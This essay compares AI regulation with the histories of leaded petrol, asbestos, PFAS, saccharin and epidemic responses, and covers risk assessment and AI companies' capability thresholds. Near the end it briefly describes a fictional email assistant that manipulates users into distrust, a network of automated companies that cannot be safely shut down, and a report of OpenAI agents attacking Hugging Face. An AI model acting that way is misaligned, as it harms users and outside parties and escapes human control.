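The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. He told the delegates that no federal law let the Public Health Service control the additive, even if it proved harmful. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed.

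Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol "if it can be shown" that the fuel was an actual hazard. But he said that nobody should discard such a valuable material on the basis of opinion. Touart, a New York doctor whose hospital had treated Bayway workers, proposed the opposite rule. He thought companies should withhold the petrol as suspect until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

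Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Alan Loeb's work to explain why Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. The company could go on selling it if it was harmless, and even if it was harmful, critics would need decades to prove it, during which the company would profit while the public bore the harm. The industry also paid for most of the research, and no court could enforce Kehoe's promise.

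Touart's rule is also flawed because, as a defender of leaded petrol observed in 1975, nobody can be certain that a substance has no ill effects. A regulator who demanded complete proof of safety would never approve anything. Drug regulators avoid this problem by naming the trials that a company has to pass.

After the conference the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists, who compared 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. The drivers had used it for about two years. Seven months after the conference, the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund further study. Instead, the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any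 further research. Newspapers reported that leaded petrol was safe, and sales resumed in 1926.

The committee's decision was defensible given what doctors could measure then. It was in effect a provisional approval that depended on monitoring, which the government never arranged.

### Patterson and the end of leaded petrol

Kehoe dominated American research on lead for nearly forty years, in a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him. He found lead in everyone he tested, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and that the body excreted as much as it took in. He also maintained that lead did not poison young children until their blood contained about 80 micrograms per decilitre.

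Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this in 1965, arguing that Kehoe had confused a typical amount of lead with a natural one. Patterson estimated that air contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, compared with 1 microgram in American cities, 2,000 times as much. He put the lead in an average American's body at about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe could not have seen this by comparing Americans with one another, because he had no uncontaminated group. According to Caltech, Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

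The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The agency commissioned a scientific review from the National Research Council, but *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the EPA did not rely on it, partly because several panel members had ties to the oil and lead industries. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled by five votes to four that a significant risk was enough, so Kehoe's rule no longer applied, at least to petrol.

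Convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduce children's IQ did not appear until 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. Leaded petrol is therefore an example of both a long delay and an agency acting on uncertain evidence and being right. A change in the car industry's interests also helped the agency. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins converters, so the companies that had promoted leaded petrol now needed unleaded. Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

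### Estimating the lost IQ

In a national survey of 1976–80, 99.8 per cent of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a far larger share than in Flint during its water crisis. Nearly 80 per cent had more than 10, as *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated what such exposure had done to Americans alive in 2015:

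1. They took children's blood lead from national surveys, which began in 1976, and used petrol consumption to estimate it for earlier years.
2. They combined these levels with population figures to work out how many people had grown up with blood lead in each of seven ranges.
3. They assigned each range an IQ loss based on earlier studies of children, and added up the losses.

The total loss was about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. McFarland and colleagues did not measure anyone's IQ, so the total depends on how well earlier studies estimated the effect of each level of lead. Many reports attribute the whole loss to petrol, although some of the lead in children's blood came from paint, pipes and food.

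A person can't notice losing 2.6 IQ points, but the loss matters across a population. The average IQ is 100, and about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2.6 points, about 3.4 per cent would score below 70, an increase of nearly half. None of the additional people could show that lead caused their low score. The same three researchers have since applied their method to mental illness, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024).

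### Asbestos and the chemicals law of 1976

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that does not burn, so manufacturers used it in insulation, roofing, cement and brakes. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and Britain introduced dust rules for asbestos factories the next year. In the United States, Irving Selikoff and his colleagues used union records to trace 632 insulation workers. They reported in 1964 that 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected from national death rates.

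Americans used more asbestos in 1973 than in any other year, long after the first warnings. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. A builder who installed asbestos in 1950 might have seen no cases among his workmates until the 1970s or later. This lag explains part of the delay in regulation, but not why governments were slow to act on the lung scarring asbestos also causes, which doctors had documented much earlier.

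The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without first reviewing their safety. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people. To make a company test a chemical, the EPA first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. A chemical could therefore stay untested because the agency lacked the evidence to demand a test. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but the law required no standard set of tests, and the company could go ahead if the agency did not object.

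This law made it hard to ban even asbestos, which had seemed an easy case. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that would have banned almost all asbestos products in stages. A federal appeals court struck down most of it in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but they ruled that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail and had given too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes.

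The judges also criticized the cost. The EPA estimated that the whole ban would save between 148 and 202 lives and cost $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. But the ban on asbestos pipe alone would save three lives at a cost of $128–227 million, and the court's objection to that part of the rule was reasonable. However, the agency had calculated costs and benefits only up to 2000, and the judges would not let it use unquantified later benefits to justify expensive bans. A 13-year calculation is poorly suited to a product that can stay in buildings for decades and cause cancer decades after that.

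The EPA completed no other ban of an existing chemical under the Act for 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and gave the agency deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. It also made it easier for the agency to order tests and required it to decide whether a new chemical was safe before a company could sell it. In return, industry gained some protection from new state restrictions. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some factories up to twelve years to stop using it.

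Even after the reform, the EPA must find that a chemical already on the market poses an unreasonable risk before it can restrict it, and companies do not have to prove that the chemical is safe. The European Union went further in 2006, when it adopted a law requiring companies to register safety data for most chemicals they make or import in large amounts.

### What DuPont knew about PFAS

DuPont used a PFAS called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen, begins its account around 1961, when DuPont's toxicologists found that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. In 1981 the company learned that two of seven babies born to women who worked in its Teflon division had eye defects. By 1984 it knew that PFOA had reached the local water supply, but it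 did not tell the people drinking the water.

The public learned of this mainly because a farmer near the plant sued DuPont in 1999 over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's files and sent a long summary to the EPA in 2001, about 40 years after the rat experiments.

PFOA was already in use in 1976, so the chemicals law did not require a review of its safety. But the law did require companies to report evidence of substantial risk immediately. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding such evidence, and in 2005 the company, which had annual sales of more than $25 billion, settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability. A duty to report is weak if the penalty for withholding evidence costs a company less than disclosing it would. California's SB 53 also relies on companies' reports, and its maximum fine is smaller than DuPont's settlement.

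A lawsuit by local residents led to the research that the law had not required. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and health information. By 2012, a panel of independent scientists had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The panel did not find a probable link with birth defects or prostate cancer, although DuPont's early data had raised concerns about both. DuPont's data were therefore not a reliable indication of which diseases PFOA causes, but they gave ample reason to investigate it decades earlier.

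### AI as the new asbestos

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told a reporter that machine learning is widespread even though "at no point did you explicitly install it" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He thought it might have harmful effects that people would regret only when it was too late to remove it all. In *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2020), he added that machine learning spreads because it seems to work so well, and that nobody considers the public interest when companies install it.

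The same year, Zittrain applied the comparison to medicine (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). MIT researchers had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's image software then classified it as guacamole with complete certainty. A program that reads medical scans could have a similar weakness that its users never notice.

Zittrain's asbestos comparison fits AI components that companies build into other products better than it fits a chatbot that people choose to open. A hospital may not know that its scheduling software contains a language model, or which one. British law requires those responsible for workplaces and other non-domestic buildings to find out where the asbestos is and keep a record. Although Zittrain does not propose it in these interviews, hospitals, banks and public agencies could keep similar records of the AI models in their software to help them find a faulty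 one quickly.

The writer Cory Doctorow uses the asbestos analogy differently, to describe harm to jobs and finance rather than a hidden poison. In Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), he calls AI the asbestos "we are shoveling into the walls of our society". In his account, salesmen persuade employers to replace workers with AI that cannot do the work. When the investment bubble bursts, AI companies switch off their unprofitable models, but by then the experienced workers have retired or retrained.

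His argument therefore depends on the AI being easy to remove, whereas asbestos is dangerous partly because it stays in the wall. The lasting harm he describes is the loss of skilled people. He also expects some AI to outlive the crash, and advises universities to prepare for cheap chips and promising open-source models. He could be wrong about the bubble and still right about the skills, because a workplace can lose skills even if its AI supplier prospers.

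### Bogen's case for environmental health law

Bogen argues that AI policy should learn from the regulation of chemicals and radiation. Like a toxic substance, an AI system may do obvious, immediate harm to some people and slow, small harm to many others. Her example of slow harm is a hiring program that repeatedly ranks certain candidates lower. Suppose it reduces their chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent (invented figures). Over a million applications, they would lose 10,000 interviews, but no single applicant could show that the program was the reason they didn't get one.

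By the 1970s, federal agencies were in a similar position with chemicals. Chemists could detect much smaller amounts than before, and studies suggested that low doses might cause cancer. Agencies used different methods and drew widely different conclusions from the same data, and both companies and campaigners sued them. Congress directed the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy's 1983 report, known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four steps. The table adds an AI example that is not in Bogen's essay.

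| Step | Question about a chemical | Question about a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause cancer at all? | Can it make users more isolated? |
| Dose-response | How does the risk change with the dose? | How does the risk change with hours of use? |
| Exposure assessment | How much do people take in? | How many people use it, and for how long? |
| Risk characterization | How many cancers are likely, and how sure are we? | How many users will it harm, and how sure are we? |

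The Red Book separated this assessment from risk management, the decision about what to do. Scientists may estimate that a chemical will cause one cancer per 100,000 people, but they cannot determine from their data whether its benefits justify that risk. If officials mix assessment and management, they may adjust the estimate to suit a decision they have already made, or present a political choice as a scientific finding. The 2016 chemicals law separates the two tasks by barring the EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but requiring it to do so when it chooses a restriction.

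Bogen sees the same confusion when a developer declares a model fit for release. The company may have already settled the question by choosing an easy test, and outsiders often cannot check its methods. She wants companies and governments to state openly how much risk they are accepting. A developer could publish its test results separately from its reasons for considering them good enough, so that critics could accept the results but dispute the reasons.

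### How the curve can decide the result

Even with this separation, scientists have to make assumptions that affect policy. The most important assumption is about the dose-response curve, which describes how risk changes with dose. Researchers usually give animals large doses, because small ones would cause too few tumours to measure, and then use the assumed curve to estimate the effect of the much smaller doses that people receive.

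Suppose that a daily dose of 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in an extra 20 of every 100 rats, and that fifty million people take in a thousandth of that dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. A straight-line model assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, while a threshold model assumes no risk below a certain dose, here 1 milligram per kilogram. For simplicity, both models assume that people react as rats do.

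| Model | Added risk per person at 0.1 mg | Added cancers among 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% ÷ 1,000 = 0.02% | 10,000 |
| Threshold at 1 mg | 0 | 0 |

Both models fit the experimental results. At the lower dose, a scientist would need 5,000 rats to expect one added tumour, and many more to be sure the chemical caused it. Whoever chooses the model therefore largely decides whether the chemical appears harmless or appears to cause thousands of cancers.

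Both models can underestimate harm, as lead shows. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study of young children that estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and only 2.5 more as it rose from 10 to 30. A straight line from zero to the total loss at 30 would predict a loss of 3.3 points at 10, less than half the study's estimate. Kehoe's threshold of 80 would predict no loss anywhere in this range.

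How the risk from AI rises with use would affect which users a regulator worried about. If the risk from a companion chatbot rose in a straight line with use, a hundred million people who used it for a few minutes a day might suffer more harm in total than a few heavy users. If harm began only after several hours a day, a limit for heavy users might be enough. But an hour of conversation is a much cruder measure of exposure than a milligram, because one hour might be spent on recipes and another might encourage a delusion.

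Bogen gives two examples of governments changing these assumptions for political reasons. The first concerns American radiation rules, which have used the straight-line model since the 1950s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the model in 2021, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it and adopt fixed limits within 18 months. According to Bogen, the order cited no supporting evidence. Radiation's effects at very low doses are still hard to measure, so the straight line is partly a cautious policy choice, and a government may revise it. She objects that the order presented a change of policy as a correction of the science. In the second example, an EPA official told the agency to stop using its main programme for assessing individual chemicals and to leave the assessments to its policy offices.

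Bogen also acknowledges that better measurement will not settle every dispute. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought that risk assessment made political questions look technical, and that pursuing more precise figures could become a permanent excuse for delay. Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, defined risk as "hazard + outrage", where outrage is what the public cares about and experts who calculate hazards tend to ignore. Bogen thinks AI experts make this mistake when they neglect facial recognition, discriminatory hiring tools and fake intimate images. She adds that outrage without a factual basis can distract from serious harms.

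### Saccharin as a false alarm

Bogen briefly mentions artificial sweeteners, whose history shows how a cautious assumption can go wrong. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred the FDA from approving a food additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. The clause combined risk assessment with risk management, because once a study had found cancer in animals, the agency could not consider how large the risk was for people.

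In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin made up as much as 5 per cent of the rats' food, and critics calculated that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match that dose. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, in 1969. People with diabetes and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

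Large studies of people found no clear overall increase in bladder cancer, though one showed weak signs of a higher risk in some heavy users. Researchers later found that large doses of saccharin irritate rats' bladders through a process that does not appear to occur in people. A threshold model was probably right in this case. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress ended the label requirement.

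The alarm over saccharin was very probably false, but it did little harm because saccharin stayed on sale throughout. Congress corrected the mistake quickly because millions of people knew they were about to lose a product they used every day. The outrage that Sandman wanted regulators to respect was directed at the regulator. People breathing lead from car exhaust had no comparable reason to complain, because they did not know how much harm it was doing.

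### Whether people can remove AI again

AI seems easier to correct than asbestos, which has to be dealt with one building at a time. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, or shut it down, as Anthropic did for several weeks in 2026.

Withdrawing a product ends the exposure but may not undo the harm. Blood lead fell quickly once refiners reduced the lead in petrol, but people who were children in the early 1970s did not recover the IQ they had lost. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, compare algorithms with small amounts of lead in food, which can slowly damage mental health although no single meal has a noticeable effect. In one of their fictional examples, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about other people. By the time anyone notices, years later, many users have become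 excessively distrustful. The company could fix the assistant in a day, but that would not restore users' trust in one another.

Published weights are more like asbestos, since the developer can't recall the copies. Old models lose much of their commercial appeal as better ones appear, so most people would probably stop using a faulty one without being told to. But this helps little against misuse, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for his purpose.

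Dependence can also make a model hard to withdraw. Critch and Russell imagine a network of automated companies that gradually becomes harmful, but that nobody can safely shut down because people rely on it for their basic needs. A more ordinary case would be a hospital that stopped training staff to read scans and would need years to train replacements if it cancelled its AI contract. Lead was easier to give up because refiners had other ways to prevent knock, and the EPA gave them time to change. Regulators could make AI easier to withdraw by requiring essential services to show that they can work without a particular model.

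Frequent model updates would also make it hard for researchers to tell which version had caused a harm. Selikoff could study workers who had handled much the same material for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within a year or so, and users may have tried a dozen versions before a slow harm appears. If nearly everyone used AI, researchers would face Patterson's problem of finding people who had not been exposed. They could reduce both difficulties by recruiting users and non-users early, following them for years and recording which models they used.

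Bogen concedes that regulators deal with a reasonably finite set of chemicals and that the physics of radiation does not change, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can change how safe one is. She also concedes that restrictions on systems that produce text and images affect free expression, which is rarely an issue with industrial chemicals. The first difference may be smaller than she suggests. The EPA had some 62,000 existing chemicals to consider but chose only ten for its first reviews under the 2016 law, so it too has faced more products than it could assess.

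### A burden of proof for AI

Neither Kehoe's rule nor Touart's suits AI if applied strictly. Under Kehoe's, governments would have to prove harm before acting, and would depend on evidence that developers largely control. Touart's would prevent developers from releasing any general-purpose model, because they could not prove that it would never cause harm.

The chemicals law suggests a compromise similar to Casper and colleagues' distinction between process rules and substantive ones. An AI regulator could order tests without first showing that a model was dangerous, but would need evidence of a serious risk before it withdrew the model. This would avoid the fault in the 1976 Act that kept chemicals from being tested. The regulator would also have to choose who ran the tests. The delegates of 1925 understood this when they asked for an investigation paid for entirely out of public funds,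 but the government left the later research to the industry.

A law that applied only to new models would repeat another fault of the 1976 Act, which let companies go on selling untested chemicals. Developers replace most AI models quickly, so exempting existing models would matter less than it did for asbestos or PFOA. The exemption would be more serious for published weights and for older models inside products whose owners have no reason to update them.

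## Epidemics: acting before the harm is visible

Governments had decades to act on lead and asbestos, but in an epidemic a single week can matter, which makes it harder to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence. The British government waited too long to act on COVID-19 in early 2020, while the American government vaccinated tens of millions of people in 1976 against a swine flu that did not spread.

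### England in March 2020

England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to isolate. On 16 March it advised everyone to keep their distance, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarizes the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

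In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated the harm caused by England's delay in locking down. They fitted a model of the epidemic in each of England's seven health-service regions to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood. They then reran the model with different lockdown dates.

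| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | – |
| 30 March | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The difference between the first two rows is 23,000 deaths, the same figure the Inquiry gives for a lockdown one week earlier. It depends on the assumption that people would have cut their contacts as much on 16 March as they did a week later, although they would have heard of fewer deaths. The count also stops on 1 July, so it excludes the second wave. That wave could have been larger, because fewer people would have been immune after the first, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

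*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses another model and estimates that acting a week earlier could have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two models differ, so the exact number of deaths avoided is uncertain, but the effect is large in both. In most of the drug cases, a stricter rule meant a longer wait for patients, whereas earlier restrictions here might have saved lives and also reduced restrictions overall.

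### How much a delay matters

Something that doubles every *T* days grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* days. If it doubles every three days, it grows about fivefold in one week, 25-fold in two and 645-fold in four.

Deaths lag infections, which makes the delay worse. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 1 per cent of infected people died at the start of the first wave. If a fatal infection takes three weeks to kill and infections double every three days, one death implies that about 100 people caught the disease three weeks earlier. That number has since doubled seven times, to about 12,800. Testing could have revealed infections sooner, but tests were scarce. In the United States, this was partly because of the approval rules described earlier.

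Real epidemics do not follow the formula for long. In the model of England, a week's delay multiplied deaths by 1.9 or 2.7 rather than by five, probably in part because people had started to avoid one another before the lockdown. The formula also holds only if growth continues, and in 1976 American officials had to decide without knowing whether it would.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one soldier died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Investigators eventually identified 13 sick men and signs of infection in as many as 500 recruits. By March they had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

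A new health secretary later commissioned a review from Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how officials made the danger sound greater as the news moved up through the government. On 10 March most members of the CDC's vaccine committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody stated a number at the meeting. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility". On 15 March, although no new evidence had arrived since the meeting, the health secretary of the time, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans.

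The memory of 1918, when influenza killed about half a million Americans, explains much of this. Officials swapped stories about it at Mathews's staff meeting, and he gave colleagues and President Ford copies of a new book on the subject. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, disagree with Neustadt and Fineberg about who was responsible, and write that the CDC deliberately underemphasized 1918 in its presentation. But Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll second among its "facts", so Neustadt and Fineberg's account is more convincing.

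Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover them against lawsuits, and vaccination did not begin until 1 October. By 16 December, clinics and doctors had vaccinated more than 40 million people. In that time, only one person was known to have caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

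Doctors had meanwhile reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate that the vaccine made the syndrome 7.6 times as likely and caused about ten cases per million vaccinations, or about 400 cases among the 40 million people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which would mean about 20 deaths in that group. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

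Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the risk from the vaccine would have looked trivial if the virus had spread. A rough calculation gives them some support. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance that the virus would spread and, if it did, a 2 per cent chance that it would be as deadly as Mathews feared. The combined chance of a million deaths is then 0.04 per cent, which gives 400 expected deaths. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people at the rate in the review, so the vaccine was worth having even at these very long odds.

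The calculation does not show that officials should have used the vaccine immediately. Storing it until a second outbreak could have kept much of the protection and spared people the side effects in a year without an epidemic. The protection lost by waiting would have depended on how quickly officials could vaccinate people once the virus reappeared.

### Preparing and acting as separate decisions

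Neustadt and Fineberg criticized experts who were overconfident in theories built on little evidence, and health officials who were too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. They found that party politics was not to blame. They also thought officials had decided more than they needed to. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks to secure eggs for growing the vaccine. Vaccination was months away, but Sencer put the decisions to order the vaccine and to vaccinate people in one memo with one deadline. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine committee, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

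In the review's closing chapter, *Reflections*, the two recommend a different procedure:

- Decide separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it to people.
- Announce in advance what would start vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size.
- Publish the assumptions behind the plan, with probabilities if the experts will supply them.
- Ask the experts what evidence would change their advice, and what they would then recommend.
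- Have scientists from outside the field check the reasoning.

The review's appendix, *Useful Questions*, also tells officials to ask which deadlines they could move.

The main objection to waiting for a trigger is that the response might come too late. Sencer's staff pointed out that the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while air travellers could carry influenza across the country in days. Leading sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with supplies, they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. If cases doubled every three days, two months would allow 20 doublings, enough for an epidemic to run its course. But influenza does not always spread that fast, and Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 widespread outbreaks came months after the first one at an army camp. A trigger is useful only if the response can take effect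 before the harm arrives, which depends heavily on preparation.

The same separation would have helped in 2020. The Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had prepared adequately for a lockdown or planned how to end one, and they could have done both in February without restricting anybody. A trigger based on sustained spread in a second place would also have led to the right decision in both episodes. In 1976, a month of searching found no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. By early March 2020, COVID-19 had spread from China and was filling hospitals in northern Italy.

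### Comparisons between AI and pandemics

The best-known comparison of AI risk with pandemics appeared in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories compared the importance of these risks but did not claim that AI spreads like a virus or propose a particular policy.

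In February 2026, the head of an AI company compared the present to February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He suggested that AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase (Shumer, 2026, *Something big is happening in AI*). Public disbelief is poor evidence for or against a danger. Shumer is right that people can dismiss a danger shortly before it changes their lives, but people also dismissed the 1976 swine flu warnings, and in that case the sceptics were right.

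Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* replies that COVID-19 was biological and spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and courts to adopt AI over years rather than weeks. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Pavón also exaggerates the contrast, since the English estimates suggest that a government's decisions greatly affected how many people the virus killed.

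In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but call Shumer's tone and other conclusions "irresponsible". Since both sides agree that AI is improving quickly, evidence of faster progress alone cannot settle their dispute.

### Why a capability curve is not a harm curve

The usual evidence of rapid AI progress comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that a stricter version, which requires 80 per cent success, doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months".

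The table applies the growth formula to an epidemic that doubles every three days and to an AI capability that doubles every four months.

| Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 week | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 3 days | 18 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 months | 2 years | 6 | 64 times |

A month's delay matters little in AI policy, but a law that takes two years to pass falls as far behind as an epidemic response that takes 18 days. If a model can now handle 16-hour tasks, its successors in two years would handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

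That forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold growth in a year, but 196 days since 2019, or less than fourfold growth in a year. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend may continue, but it is not guaranteed to. In February 1976 the influenza expert Edwin Kilbourne extrapolated from pandemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 to warn that the next was due in 1979. The AI trend rests on many more observations, though mostly from the same kind of test.

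Even a reliable forecast of AI capability would not be enough to predict harm. In an epidemic, twice as many infections lead to roughly twice as many deaths, as long as treatment and the mix of patients stay the same. There is no similar ratio between the length of the tasks an AI model can complete and the number of people it injures. The number of injuries also depends on who can use the model, what they attempt and whether anyone stops them.

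Suppose a cyberattack takes a skilled person 40 hours. A model with a time horizon of 10 hours would seldom manage it, but after two doublings, or eight months, a model could succeed about half the time. That rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, though far too low for a hospital that wants to rely on the model. Harm might then rise suddenly from almost nothing, even though capability had grown smoothly. Defenders could also use the better model to fix the weakness first, which might prevent the harm.

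A capability curve can make the danger from AI look greater or smaller than it is. Knock and colleagues could combine test results, hospital admissions and deaths to follow the epidemic from infection to harm. AI regulators cannot yet do the same, because they have few reliable figures on injuries.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI have safety policies that resemble the trigger Neustadt and Fineberg proposed. Each company names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and ties them to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A "High" model could make known routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up entirely new routes, and also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling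 Policy has its own thresholds, including one for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

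OpenAI began applying its thresholds to cyberattacks the same month, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model had reached that level. It began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

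The CDC's laboratory chief reasoned the same way in 1976, when he told colleagues they had to allow for a pandemic because they could not disprove one. A precaution taken on such grounds is easier to defend when it can be reversed. Unlike a vaccination, a restriction set by OpenAI can be loosened if it proves unnecessary.

These policies still fall short of the 1976 recommendations because each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in this field, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model may help experts without enabling them to invent a new weapon. But the company should say which further test result would have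 changed its judgement, much as Alexander wanted the vaccine committee to.

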